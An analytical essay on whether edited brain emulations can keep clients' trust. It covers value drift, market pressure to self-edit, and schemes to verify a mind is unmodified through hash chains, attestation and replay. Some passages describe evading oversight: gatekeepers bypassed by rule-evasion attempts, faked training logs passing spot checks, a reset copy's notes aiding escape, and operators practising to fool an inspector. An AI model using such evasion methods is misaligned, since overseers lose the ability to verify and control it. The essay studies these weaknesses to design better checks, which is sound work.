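The blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar drift in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into a murderer, and he refuses it at any price. Then someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. Then he gets the same offer again. He might originally have wanted to stop after five pills, but when he decides about the sixth, he has only 95 percent of his original reluctance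 and is a little more willing to go on.

Gandhi judges each pill by his present values, as the theorem requires, but he doesn't foresee that taking the first will lead him to take all the others. If he did, he would refuse it or find a way to stop at five. The offer of money also puts the case outside the theorem, because it rewards him for the edit itself.

Alexander compares the pills to the passing of time for someone playing a computer game late at night. The player always values the next ten minutes of play more than ten minutes of sleep, so he keeps putting off bed. He does better to commit early in the evening to stopping at midnight, because it is a round number and he will find it hard to justify changing later. For the accountant, "no edits" is an easier rule to keep than "only small edits", because each new edit will seem small to the person she has become.

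As another safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind observe the effects of later edits and approve or veto them. The original Gandhi would then decide whether to allow each pill. The accountant would have to keep her snapshot where she could not alter it, because her later self might disagree with its decisions.

### Pressure to edit

An emulation that refuses an edit might not earn enough to keep running. Hanson expects competition between copies to push almost all wages down to at most about four times the cost of running an emulation. Shulman considers the harsher case in which wages barely cover that cost. Suppose hardware rents for 100 units a month and the accountant earns 105. If her rivals accept an edit that makes them 10 percent more productive, they earn about 115 and can bid the rent up to 110. She then has to accept the edit too, find other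 money or stop running. Shulman warns that such competition could force emulations to adopt edits that raise productivity but risk insanity or changed values.

Concern for her clients might even lead her to accept. Suppose the edit has a 5 percent chance of destroying that concern, but if she refuses and goes out of business, there is a 20 percent chance that her replacement will be dishonest. By her present values, the edit is better for her clients. If she accepted such an edit every year, though, the chance that she had lost her concern for them would reach about 40 percent after ten years.

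Market pressure can also favour good character. Hanson expects the most productive emulations to be conscientious and agreeable. Citing Hanson's book, Oesterheld adds in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* that editors who could adjust single traits could make emulations especially thoughtful and friendly. He also expects more regulation than Hanson does, which might reduce the pressure to accept risky edits. But an employer may want an accountant who is loyal to the firm rather than honest with outsiders. Bostrom and Shulman worry particularly about pressure to adopt extreme loyalty to one faction, which could lead rival factions to demand the same of their members.

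The accountant might also edit herself to feel better. Bostrom and Shulman count a greater capacity to enjoy life and withstand adversity among the benefits of editing, and removing crippling anxiety would be understandable. But suppose her worry about mistakes makes her check everything three times. She wants to keep the worry for her clients' sake, but when she thinks about how she will feel tomorrow, she is closer to the chess program that rewrites its goal. Most people care about both, so an edit for relief may be more tempting than one explicitly meant to make them care less about others.

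Some edits would happen without consent. Bostrom and Shulman mention governments that instil loyalty and criminals who manipulate their victims. They also note that attackers could practise on exact copies until they found a weakness, then use it against the entire clan. A client might hire ten members of the accountant's clan to check one another's work. If each attack had an independent 1 percent chance of success, compromising all ten would be almost impossible, but if one method worked on every copy, the chance could be as high as 1 percent.

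Hanson expects most emulations to fear the theft of their minds and to have many ways of preventing it. He also argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. But a thief could still profit from editing an accountant who controls a large payroll, because the gain would come mainly from the payroll rather than her wages.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that a mind will protect its new motives, which also affects how many altered minds there would be at any time. Suppose that 2 percent of honest accountants become indifferent to their clients each year. If half of the indifferent ones were restored annually, they would level off at about 4 percent of the total. If none ever wanted to go back and nobody else restored them, they would make up 33 percent after 20 years and 87 percent after a century. Goal preservation makes honest minds less likely to choose such a change,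 but it also makes the change last if it happens.

An honest emulation would probably rarely choose to abandon its values outright. Small edits for productivity or comfort seem much more likely, especially if wages are low. The number of forced edits would depend mostly on security.

### When a good reputation becomes a temptation

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that can cheat its clients and start again under a new identity. The model doesn't include self-editing, but it shows how a growing reputation can change the reasons for editing one's own mind.

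An agent's reputation has two parts, its average rating and the amount of evidence behind that rating. As either rises, clients entrust the agent with a larger volume of business, v. In each period the agent can work honestly and earn a fee f per unit of business, or steal a share θ of everything clients have entrusted to it. If it steals, it pays a fixed cost to start again with a poor reputation. The agent values income one period away at β times income now.

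A better reputation gives the agent more to lose and more to steal. If its reputation changes very slowly, future honest work is worth about fv/(1 − β), while a theft brings in θv at once. Without a deposit that clients could seize, temptation grows with reputation when

θ > f/(1 − β).

In the paper's baseline case, the fee is 6 percent, a thief can take 70 percent, starting again costs 0.05, and a new identity attracts 1 percent of the largest possible volume. The table uses these values in the formula for slowly changing reputations.

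| Value of income one period away (β) | Volume of business | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.66 |

When the agent's patience, β, is 0.90, it stays honest while clients give it little business but steals once the volume passes about 0.45. At β = 0.95, more business only strengthens its reason to stay honest. An edit that made the accountant slightly less patient could therefore lead her to steal once her good reputation had brought in enough business, even if her opinion of theft stayed the same.

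An emulated mind that can be edited can also blame its cheating on an edit. Gatta and colleagues show that, for a given value of future business, cheating becomes more attractive when more of the agent's reputation survives it. Suppose the accountant steals at full volume, claims she had been edited, and shows clients that an operator has restored her from an old snapshot. If they believe her and give her half of their former business, the theft and the honest work that follows are together worth 1.27 at β = 0.95, more than the 1.20 she would get by staying honest. Clients could avoid this problem by never accepting the excuse, but they would then also punish accountants who really had been edited against their will.

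An emulated mind's good reputation only tempts a thief who edits her from outside. He can take 70 percent of whatever her clients entrust to her, and he loses nothing when they stop trusting her. The better her record, the more he can afford to spend on reaching her files. The chance of a hidden edit would then rise with the quality of her record, whereas it is constant in the simple replacement model.

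### What an edit adds to betrayal

It might seem that nobody would edit herself in order to betray a client. An accountant without scruples doesn't need an edit to steal the payroll, and one with firm scruples would refuse an edit that made her a thief.

One exception is an accountant with mixed feelings. She might want the money to keep a failing copy of herself running, yet feel unable to take it. Silencing her conscience for one night would serve a purpose she already has, much as some people drink for courage.

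Another emulated mind with a reason to edit itself is an opportunist who expects her clients to test her. She could save a snapshot of herself and have an accomplice edit her into a sincerely honest person with no memory of the plan, so that she really would be honest during the tests. The accomplice would then restore the snapshot on the day she receives the payroll.

The tests could be thorough. Hanson thinks emulations could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. Shulman expects testers to combine psychological examinations and staged situations with direct observation of the software. If the accountant already planned to edit herself, testers might find the plan in her thoughts, just as they might find a plan to steal. They could also put a copy of her in a simulation and have someone offer the copy a share of the payroll in return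 for accepting an edit.

This would help against accountants who already have such a plan or would readily agree to one, but not against an edit that nobody has thought of yet or that somebody else is planning. Suppose again that one accountant in five will undergo a harmful edit before the important transaction. Of every 100 accountants, 8 are planning the edit and another 12 will undergo one they don't yet know about. A test that catches 90 percent of the planners and never flags anyone else would lower a client's estimate of the danger from 20 percent to about 14 percent, and a perfect test would lower it only to about 13 percent.

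The disguised opportunist's plan is in the accomplice's head and the operator's schedule, so a client would have to look there. The honest accountant might also discover it herself. Her present values would make her want to cancel the restoration and warn the client, so the opportunist has to hide the plan from her as carefully as from everyone else. A mind's protection of its current values, which makes a harmful edit hard to undo, would help the client here.

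### Editing oneself to be trustworthy

An emulation might also edit itself to become more honest. In 1987 the economist Robert Frank argued that a self-interested person who could choose her own preferences might choose to have a conscience, as long as others could recognise it reasonably well. They would then trust her with opportunities they would deny to an opportunist. A year earlier, in *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier had argued that it can be rational for people to become disposed to keep agreements with others who will do the same, even when breaking one would benefit them more. He thought it enough for people to be "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing.

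The accounting game from the discussion of reputation shows how good those judgments have to be. Suppose the accountant meets each client only once. The client judges her character correctly with probability a, and gives her full access only if she seems honest. If she has edited herself to be honest, she earns 2 when the client recognises it and 0 when the client does not, or 2a on average. As an opportunist, she earns 1 when the client sees through her and 3 when the client is fooled, which averages 3 − 2a. Honesty pays better if

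2a > 3 − 2a,

that is, if clients are right more than 75 percent of the time. At 90 percent, the honest accountant earns 1.8 and the opportunist 1.2. At 60 percent, the figures are reversed.

Goal preservation does not rule out such an edit for an opportunist. She wants money, and an honest successor would earn more because clients treat honest people better. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues also doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that nobody responds to the edit itself. A mind that already cares about honesty has a simpler reason to edit itself, which is that it may want protection against its own weak moments. Bostrom and Shulman list such protection among the possible benefits of editing, along with stable promises and greater virtue. An edit that made the accountant more patient could also discourage theft, because she would then have to steal more to make up for losing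 her clients.

Emulations might be easier to judge than the people Frank and Gauthier wrote about, because others could test their copies and inspect their software. But clients must also be able to tell whether the edit is still in place when they hand over the payroll. If they can't tell an honest accountant from an opportunist at all, a is one half, and in the one-time game an accountant earns 1 by being honest and 2 by being an opportunist. Hidden edits would then make an honest accountant harder to trust and discourage an opportunist from becoming honest.

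## What staying unmodified could mean

If hidden edits make clients wary of emulated accountants, an honest accountant could promise to stay unmodified. But learning alters her files every day, so she has to say which changes count as modifications. She could do so in at least five ways.

### Five definitions

| Definition | Permits | Forbids | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen snapshot: an operator restarts the same stored state for each task | Any change during a task | Carrying a change over to the next task | She starts every task with the same character and memories |
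| No outside writes: only her own experience may change her | Learning, forgetting and changing her mind | Direct changes to her files | She has lived through whatever changed her |
| Protected values: the part of her files that holds her values stays fixed | Changes everywhere else, including edits | Changes to the protected part | The protected part is the same as before |
| Declared edits: she announces each edit and somebody approves it | Approved edits and all ordinary learning | Secret or unapproved edits | Clients know about every edit |
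| Fixed tests: she keeps giving the same answers to a set of questions | Changes that leave those answers alone | Changes that alter them | The same behaviour on those questions |

"No outside writes" restricts the ways she may change but doesn't limit how much she changes. Over twenty years she could become a very different person, as anyone might, without breaking her promise.

Protecting her values only works if they sit in a part of her files that somebody can find and fix in place. Restoring the written description of Tallam's AI agent, for example, left most of the change in its behaviour in place. Tallam also proposes a score for how hard each part of such an agent is to govern:

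score = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05).

The written description scores 0.02, the memories 0.61 and the model's weights 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs as illustrations and did not measure them, but the order is plausible. The written description is the part people can read and most easily protect, but it may have little influence on conduct. Keeping a part fixed would also stop the accountant from learning that something she had always done was wrong.

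*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) offers a detailed model for declared edits. It defines an AI agent by its identity, memory and code, all of which may change. The agent remains the same agent as long as records link each version to the previous one and somebody with authority approved the changes. Restarting the agent or moving it to another machine doesn't change its identity. An approved change of identity produces a new version of the same agent, and a copy under independent control is a new agent.

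However, Zhao and Zhao treat the language model an agent runs on as replaceable. They count an agent as the same after a switch from Codex to Claude, which for an emulation would be like replacing the brain and keeping the diary. They say their results don't show that an agent behaves the same way afterwards. Clients can therefore use a complete list of edits to see when to be careful, but not to predict how the emulation will behave.

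*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) uses fixed tests to detect drift. It defines an "identity hash", a short code computed from an agent's average behaviour on a standard set of probing inputs. An average can hide changes that cancel out, for instance if the accountant became stricter with small clients and more lenient with large ones.

### Six hard cases

| Case | Frozen snapshot | No outside writes | Protected values | Declared edits | Fixed tests |
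|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired hardware fault | Allowed | Allowed if the repair restores exactly what was lost | Allowed on the same condition | Allowed if announced | Passes |
| Simulated drug | Wears off by the next restart | Forbidden | Allowed if it doesn't alter the protected part | Allowed with approval | Fails if her answers change |
| Therapy | Lost at the next restart | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed without approval | Fails if her answers change |
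| A year of chosen propaganda | Lost at the next restart | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed without approval | Fails only if the tests cover its subject |
| Faster running speed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on whether speed counts as an edit | Passes |
| Restored backup | Required | Forbidden | Allowed if the protected part matches | Allowed with approval | Passes if the backup gives the same answers |

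Suppose a faulty chip corrupts some of the accountant's memories, and the operator restores the correct values from a second copy. A strict ban on outside writes would forbid this repair. A more sensible version would allow any write that puts her in the state she would have been in without the fault. The operator can do this easily if he notices the fault at once. If he notices a month later, the fault may have affected everything she has learned since, and he has no stored copy of the mind she would otherwise have had.

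Some faults may be too small to matter. *Replication Ethics* (2017) argues that a glitch hardly affects the value of an emulated life if it briefly gives a pixel of the visual field a slightly different shade, or subtly alters an emotion, with no later consequences. This argument is about value rather than trust, but clients could also reasonably ignore a fault that left no lasting trace.

The drug makes it hard to say where a mind ends. Before a difficult meeting, the operator calms the accountant by changing how her simulated cells respond, which is an outside write. But a biological accountant could take a pill to the same effect, and her clients wouldn't call her modified. If the emulation had a simulated body, she could swallow a simulated pill that reached her brain through her simulated blood. Clients have good reason to count both the operator's change and the simulated pill as edits,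 because the Parkinson's patients who began to gamble had taken their medicine in the ordinary way.

Running the accountant faster doesn't change her values or memories, but she experiences more time between audits. Hanson expects emulations to be able to change speed by changing hardware, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. The earlier estimate for humans was at most a 4 percent chance a year that a disposition is redrawn. At that rate, an accountant running at human speed has a 96 percent chance of no redraw between annual audits. At ten times human speed the chance is 66 percent, and at a hundred times it is less than 2 percent.

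A commenter in the online discussion *A world of competing human emulations* similarly suspects that a much faster copy of a person would soon have different values. Another replies that people usually endorse changes in their own values. That may comfort the emulation, but her clients were relying on the old values. Time under a promise to stay unmodified should therefore be counted as she experiences it.

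The definitions differ most on whether the accountant can be restored from a backup. Restoring overwrites the whole mind, so it is the largest possible change from outside, but keeping the accountant as a frozen snapshot requires it before every task.

### Changing through chosen experience

A ban on outside writes to the accountant's files would allow both therapy and propaganda, because both change her brain through her senses and the same learning rules, without anyone writing to the files. Few clients would mind if she saw a therapist about a fear of flying, but she could also spend a year reading only authors who argue that rich clients deserve to lose their money.

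Protecting her values might not help either. She could still believe it is wrong to steal from innocent people, but learn from her reading that none of her clients are innocent.

Experiments on language models show that reading and conversation can shift a mind's positions without any edit. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them a task and then asked again. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 percent after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety. When models read assigned political texts, the shift ranged from 6.7 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2 percent for Grok 4.

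When the models chose their own material for research, their stated beliefs shifted much less, by 1.7 to 10.8 percent. That is some evidence against the worry about chosen propaganda, but these models were looking for information, not trying to change themselves. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a political position. After the self-chosen research, these choices shifted by 8.1 to 24.7 percent, and in five of the six models they shifted more than the stated beliefs. A client who only asked the accountant for her opinions might therefore underestimate how much her reading had changed her behavior.

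The comparison with an emulation is loose. The texts affected the models only while the texts were in the conversation, whereas what a person reads has lasting effects. People also have settled values, and the accountant would have little reason to choose books she expected to make her dishonest.

An emulation could change through experience much faster than a human could. At a thousand times human speed, the accountant could do a year of reading in under nine hours, so a client might find her character changed overnight even though nobody had edited her. Somebody could also choose the books for their effect. Shulman's experiments on copies would cover educational techniques, and the same method could identify in advance a reading list that would reliably make her despise her clients.

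To rule this out, she would have to limit what she reads or let someone keep a record of it. Both would intrude on her far more than a ban on edits, and few human accountants would accept either.

### Resetting a mind before its values drift

Shulman suggests preventing drift by deleting each copy before it has time to change. Testers would first examine copies of a saved emulation until they clearly understood its loyalties. Its operators would then start fresh copies for each job, and the copies would agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time. Since every copy begins with the same motives, experience would have little time to make those motives diverge.

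This would make a track record unusually informative, because every task since the snapshot would have started from the same state. In the replacement model, the chance of a redraw between tasks would be zero. But repeated tasks would add less evidence than that model suggests. Identical copies facing the same situation would probably act much the same way, so clients would learn more from ten varied tasks than from a thousand similar ones.

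Resetting also doesn't stop change during a task. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how close three language models stayed to their usual assistant character over long conversations with another model that played the user. All three drifted from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the philosophy of AI. An operator could start every copy of the accountant in the same state each morning and still not know how each would behave by evening.

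The accountant would stay stable, but she would lose what she learns. If she needs two hours to study a client's files and then works for six, restarting her every morning wastes a quarter of her time, and she never gets better at the job. Shulman's solution is to take a new snapshot once a copy has learned what the work requires. But that snapshot is a slightly different mind, so testers would have to examine it again, and after enough new snapshots the drift would return.

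One variant that people have discussed online would reset a mind after every hour of its experience but let it leave written notes for the next copy. If each hour added one minute of reading, the notes would take a full hour to read after sixty hours. Shorter summaries would help, but the copy writing them would decide what its successors knew. A copy that had come to resent the resets could also use its notes to help a later one escape. Since reading can change beliefs, a copy that has read a long history is no longer quite the mind that the testers examined.

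The moral harm could be much greater. A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, so filling it with copies that last an hour each would mean ending 2,000 copies a year. Shulman argues that some people would accept this. He cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. On some views, deleting a copy and starting another from a version saved the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. But Shulman notes that the survey asked about a person's own successor, not about another copy that carries on instead.

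The online discussion of hourly resets was just as divided. Some participants called them mass murder, while others said they would volunteer.

Resetting an emulation might also involve deceiving it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical emulation, Emma, whose makers reset her because her performance falls after about a century of experienced time. They find that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. Clients who, for the sake of honesty, insist on an accountant who is always reset to the same state might be paying for her to be deceived each time.

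### Whose promise it is

If the accountant isn't frozen, her values may change before her promise expires. The person she becomes might want an edit that she once swore never to have, and it is not obvious that the promise binds that person.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) discusses a similar problem. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks her later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and that her husband is a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

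Most people think someone of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him. On that view, she is free to agree. But Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man, and in an important sense he is no longer there to release her. Parfit holds that a person's identity over time consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. When these connections are weak enough, it can be more accurate to speak of an earlier and a later self.

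The same reasoning could undermine the accountant's promise. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) contains an earlier version of the story. Parfit asks in the paper whether a later self starts "with a clean slate", and answers that his view of identity supports saying yes. If a person can bind only her present self, an accountant whose values had changed enough could say that somebody else made the promise.

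In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) uses this principle to criticize the example. If one self can't bind another, the young man had no right to give away land that would belong to his later self. His wife will also have changed over twenty years, so she may no longer be the person who promised. If neither has changed completely, he keeps some right to release her from the promise, and she keeps some duty to refuse.

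Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving a snapshot a veto over later edits. This safeguard would avoid part of Beck's objection because the snapshot, unlike the wife, would not age between decisions. But it would know nothing about the intervening years and would depend on others to tell it truthfully what had happened. The safeguard also wouldn't settle whether the younger self has a right to decide.

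Clients don't need to settle that question. The Russian's document works because he can't revoke it alone, whether or not he still feels bound by it. Similarly, the accountant could give another person a veto over edits, or leave a deposit that clients may keep if she has an edit made. She could accept those terms in advance for anyone who later works under her name. Parfit notes that people could talk insincerely of past selves to escape blame, and that others could reply, "It was you".

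### Fixing the authority instead of the mind

*Governable Individuals*, a proposal by Qin, Luan and colleagues (July 2026), takes this approach with robots that keep learning after deployment. It starts from a weakness in attestation, which here means signed proof of what software a machine is running. A robot's memories, skills and weights change with use, so although the proof was correct when signed, before long "the deployed mind is no longer the artefact that was attested".

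Qin and colleagues therefore tie a robot's identity to a written commitment that states what the robot is for, what it must never do, what authority and skills it has, which bodies it may use, and who may update it. A short cryptographic code computed from this text serves as the robot's public identity. A separate program checks the effect of every action the robot proposes and blocks any that the commitment doesn't cover. The robot can learn freely within these limits, but only the operator can widen them, by signing a change to the commitment, which also changes the public code.

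They tested several such gatekeepers on 32 attempts to get round the rules. One that checked only the names of actions let 75 percent through, while one that traced what each action did let none through. This guarantee depends on determining an action's effects, which they say nobody can yet do reliably when a robot's actions are unrestricted. They disclose that they built the systems they use as examples, and they know of no demonstration that covers one robot's entire working life.

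Their results also suggest that a fixed test can miss a substitution. Two models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave identical answers to all 24 questions in a set meant to detect substitutions. A longer set might distinguish them, but it still wouldn't test how they behave in situations it left out.

A gatekeeper could stop the accountant from paying a new bank account without a second signature, however little she cared about her clients. It would be less useful against a forged invoice from an approved supplier, because paying it has the same effect as paying a real one. She could also lose her concern for clients through ordinary learning, and her public code wouldn't change as long as her authority stayed the same. The proposal limits what an untrustworthy mind can do, but doesn't make its past a better guide to its character.

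### What clients should ask for

The frozen snapshot is the best definition for predicting behavior on short tasks. It is also the easiest to check conclusively, because an inspector only has to compare two files, and any difference means somebody has broken the promise. But it suits few jobs that depend on experience or long relationships, and many people would find the deletions unacceptable.

For an accountant who keeps learning, a ban on outside writes is the best basis for prediction. It returns her risk of change to roughly the human level, as long as she runs at about human speed and doesn't set out to remake herself through what she reads. The ban is much harder to check, because an inspector has to distinguish changes that came from experience from changes that somebody wrote in.

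Fixed tests are the easiest to carry out, since a client needs no access to the accountant's files, but they are also the weakest. Suppose an edit makes her dishonest in one dealing in a thousand. A client who tests her on 24 dealings chosen at random has only about a 2.4 percent chance of detecting the dishonesty.

Her most useful promise would probably combine two of the definitions. She would allow no outside writes except repairs and edits that she had declared in advance, and she would report how much time she had experienced since the last inspection. That would let clients treat her record like a human's until she declared an edit, and then decide how much of it still applied.

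## How a commitment to stay unmodified could be checked

An inspector can check a ban on outside writes by replaying the accountant's day. Comparing two snapshots isn't enough, because learning alters her files too. But an emulation is a program, and a program that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs should end in the same state. The inspector starts a copy of the accountant from Monday's snapshot, feeds that copy everything she saw and heard that day, and compares the result with her snapshot from Tuesday morning. If they match, her experience accounts for the whole difference between Monday and Tuesday; otherwise, something else changed her.

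This is a replay check. The rest of a checking scheme is mainly meant to stop the operator from giving the inspector a false starting point or log.

### From a snapshot to a replay

The operator first computes a hash of the accountant's snapshot. A hash is a short code that a fixed formula produces from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given code. The operator can therefore publish the hash and keep the snapshot private. If he produces the snapshot years later, anyone can confirm it is the same one. He repeats this at the end of every interval. Five minutes would be a natural length, since Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford snapshots that often.

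During each interval, the operator logs everything that reaches the accountant from outside, with its exact timing. If the brain model includes random noise, he also has to log the seed, the starting number from which the computer generates that noise, so that a later run can reproduce it. Somebody else should choose the seeds. Otherwise the operator could run the same five minutes with different seeds and keep the version he liked best, and a replay of that version would not reveal the discarded runs. If there were a 5 percent chance that the accountant would agree to a dubious request, twenty attempts would give him a 64 percent chance of getting her agreement at least once.

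Next, he chains the hashes. Each log entry contains the hash of her state at the start of the interval, the hash of her inputs, the hash of her state at the end, and the hash of the previous entry. If somebody later alters an entry from March, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every entry since March, including those the operator has already published. Each interval must also begin in exactly the state in which the last one ended, so an editor can't change her state between intervals undetected. The editor would have to disguise the change as something that happened during an interval, and a replay of that interval would expose it.

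So far, clients have only the operator's word that this log belongs to the mind they are dealing with. An attestation is meant to give them better evidence. A manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. The chip computes a hash of the software it is running and signs the hash with that key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to sign. For the accountant, the chip would sign the hash of the emulator, the program that contains the rules her simulated cells follow, and then the hash of her state after every interval. The latest attestation would never be more than five minutes old, which would answer Qin and colleagues' worry that an attestation of a learning machine soon goes out of date.

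Finally, the inspector picks some intervals, obtains their snapshots and logs, and replays them on hardware he trusts. He has to pick the intervals after the operator publishes the hashes, and in a way the operator can't predict.

This check would not flag persuasion, since persuasion reaches the accountant through logged inputs. But a client worried about propaganda could at least ask the inspector what the accountant had been reading.

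### The same check on AI training

The closest worked-out design is for checking how AI models are trained. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asks how governments could verify that developers obey rules about training large models. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps, much as experience changes a brain. In Shavit's design, chips occasionally record a hash of the current weights, and the developer stores a transcript of the training run, including the data and random seeds. Inspectors use the transcript to re-run parts of the training and check that the resulting weights match the recorded hashes.

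*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) builds on this design. It predicts that re-running parts of a training run will verify practically every property of it, and suggests doing this in a data centre that both sides trust. It also mentions testing whether a model remembers the data that the transcript places just before a snapshot. An inspector could similarly restart the accountant from Tuesday's snapshot and ask her about Monday. Good answers would be evidence that she had lived through the Monday in the log, but they wouldn't rule out that she had also been edited. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) makes the same objection to memory tests on AI models, since a model can remember all the declared data and still have learned from data that the developer left out.

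Their own system adds a signed entry to a chain for every training step and replays some steps at random. Computing a full hash of a large model at every step would be slow, so they use a quicker fingerprint, which combines the weights in fixed, randomly chosen proportions. They prove that an edit can leave this fingerprint unchanged only if it alters many weights at once, which makes the edit easier to catch by replay. For a language model with about 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Outsiders can also ask whether a particular text was in the training data. A similar log might let the accountant's clients find out whether she had read a certain pamphlet.

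Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested how well spot checks catch fakes. In one experiment, a dishonest trainer stopped early and filled in the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of earlier statistics. A verifier replayed ten randomly chosen segments. When the trainer had faked 10 percent of the run, 31 to 49 percent of the fakes passed, depending on the type of model. When he had faked 30 percent, 2 to 4 percent passed, and when he had faked half, none did. Without replay, no statistical test of the records could tell these fakes from honest runs much better than chance. A plausible log of the accountant's life would therefore be weak evidence until somebody replayed parts of it.

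The models were small, with at most 500,000 weights, and the fakers used only one simple method. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attackers can make logs that pass such checks with less computation than honest training takes.

Replay also works best on hardware that gives exactly the same result every time, which many AI chips don't, so Nguyen and colleagues accept a replay that ends close enough to the recorded weights. They measure the error as a share of how far the weights moved during the segment, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is an error as large as the whole movement. For one type of model, the permitted error ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and one partly faked segment passed with an error of 0.58.

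Such a loose tolerance would be dangerous for the accountant's clients. An editor could split a large edit into thousands of pieces, each smaller than the change made by five minutes of ordinary learning, and all of them would pass even a replay of her entire life. To prevent this, her emulator would need to produce exactly the same result on every machine, even if that made it slower.

### How many intervals to replay

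Suppose the accountant's log holds 10,000 five-minute intervals, or about five weeks of experience, and n of them contain an edit. If an inspector replays k intervals at random, the chance that he misses every edit is close to

(1 − k/10,000)ⁿ.

The table shows the chance that he finds at least one.

| Intervals replayed | 1 edited interval | 10 edited intervals | 100 edited intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
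| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 300 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Spot checks work well against habitual editing. If an employer adjusted the accountant's mood in one interval out of every hundred, an inspector who replayed 300 intervals would miss the editing only about 5 percent of the time. But if somebody edited her once, an inspector who replayed 100 intervals would find the edit only 1 percent of the time. Removing her concern for her clients takes one interval, but the effect lasts for years. All the later intervals replay correctly, because the edited accountant did live through them.

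Editing her for a single dealing and then restoring her would leave two bad intervals, which raises the chance of detection to only 2 percent. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own scheme. They calculate that it would catch a trainer who tampered with a single segment, for example to plant a hidden fault, between 1.5 and 12 percent of the time.

To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single edit, the inspector would have to replay 9,500 of the 10,000 intervals, which takes nearly as much computing as the five weeks themselves. Because every interval has its own starting snapshot, 10,000 machines could replay them all at once, which would be faster but take the same amount of computing. If Hanson is right that most wages will fall to at most four times the cost of running an emulation, a full replay would cost at least a quarter of the accountant's pay. In Shulman's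 harsher case, where wages barely cover running costs, she couldn't afford it. One full replay is evidence for all her clients, so fifty clients could split the cost and pay 2 percent each.

The inspector might save money by replaying only the hours before a large payment, when someone has the most reason to edit the accountant. This would catch an edit made the night before, but an editor who expected the check could make the change a month earlier.

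Rare checks might deter editing if the penalties were large. A penalty of more than 10,000 units would deter an editor who would gain 100 units and faces a 1 percent chance of discovery. The accountant could put up a deposit of that size if she were rich enough, but the threat of losing it would not stop a thief who edited her from outside.

Even spot checks require the operator to keep many snapshots until the inspector has chosen which intervals to check. Nguyen and colleagues cut the storage needed by a factor of 5 to 17 by drawing segments at the end of each stage of training and letting the trainer delete the rest. But if the trainer knows that the verifier will draw ten segments in total, he can cheat safely after the tenth. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of a check, so that the trainer can't use past draws to predict later ones.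 An inspector of the accountant could do the same, for example by replaying each interval with a probability of 3 percent.

### What an inspector would see

An inspector who checks the published hashes by replaying the accountant's morning needs her snapshot and everything she read and heard. This gives him her clients' secrets as well as her own memories and private thoughts, none of which the hashes themselves reveal.

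For AI training, Shavit proposes doing the re-running on a cluster of computers that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a computation is correct without revealing the data, but they are still slow. Liu and Sharma describe a system that takes just under a second to prove a single training update for a model with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving one update of the fly brain's 125 million connections could take about 12 seconds, and an emulation would need many updates for every second of life.

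Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the private hardware, report whether it had found anything criminal, and then discard its memories of the inspection. To check the accountant, the operator could start a fresh copy of the inspector each time, let it examine her log, and delete it after it answered yes or no. A client would learn only that answer. The inspector would be easy to check because it would be a frozen snapshot whose hash anyone could compare with the published one.

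Both sides also have to believe that the inspector is honest and competent. Bostrom and Shulman propose making its source code public. They also discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements between parties who distrust each other. A more skilled party that built the bot might hide something the other could not find. They suggest that the less skilled party design the bot and the more skilled party inspect it, provided the less skilled party can build one that is good enough. Clients could likewise commission the inspector and let the accountant's operator examine it for hidden functions.

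If the inspector is public, an operator could practise on copies of it until he found a way to arrange the log so that the inspector always missed what he was hiding. Using several inspectors with different designs would make this harder.

### Living the same minutes twice

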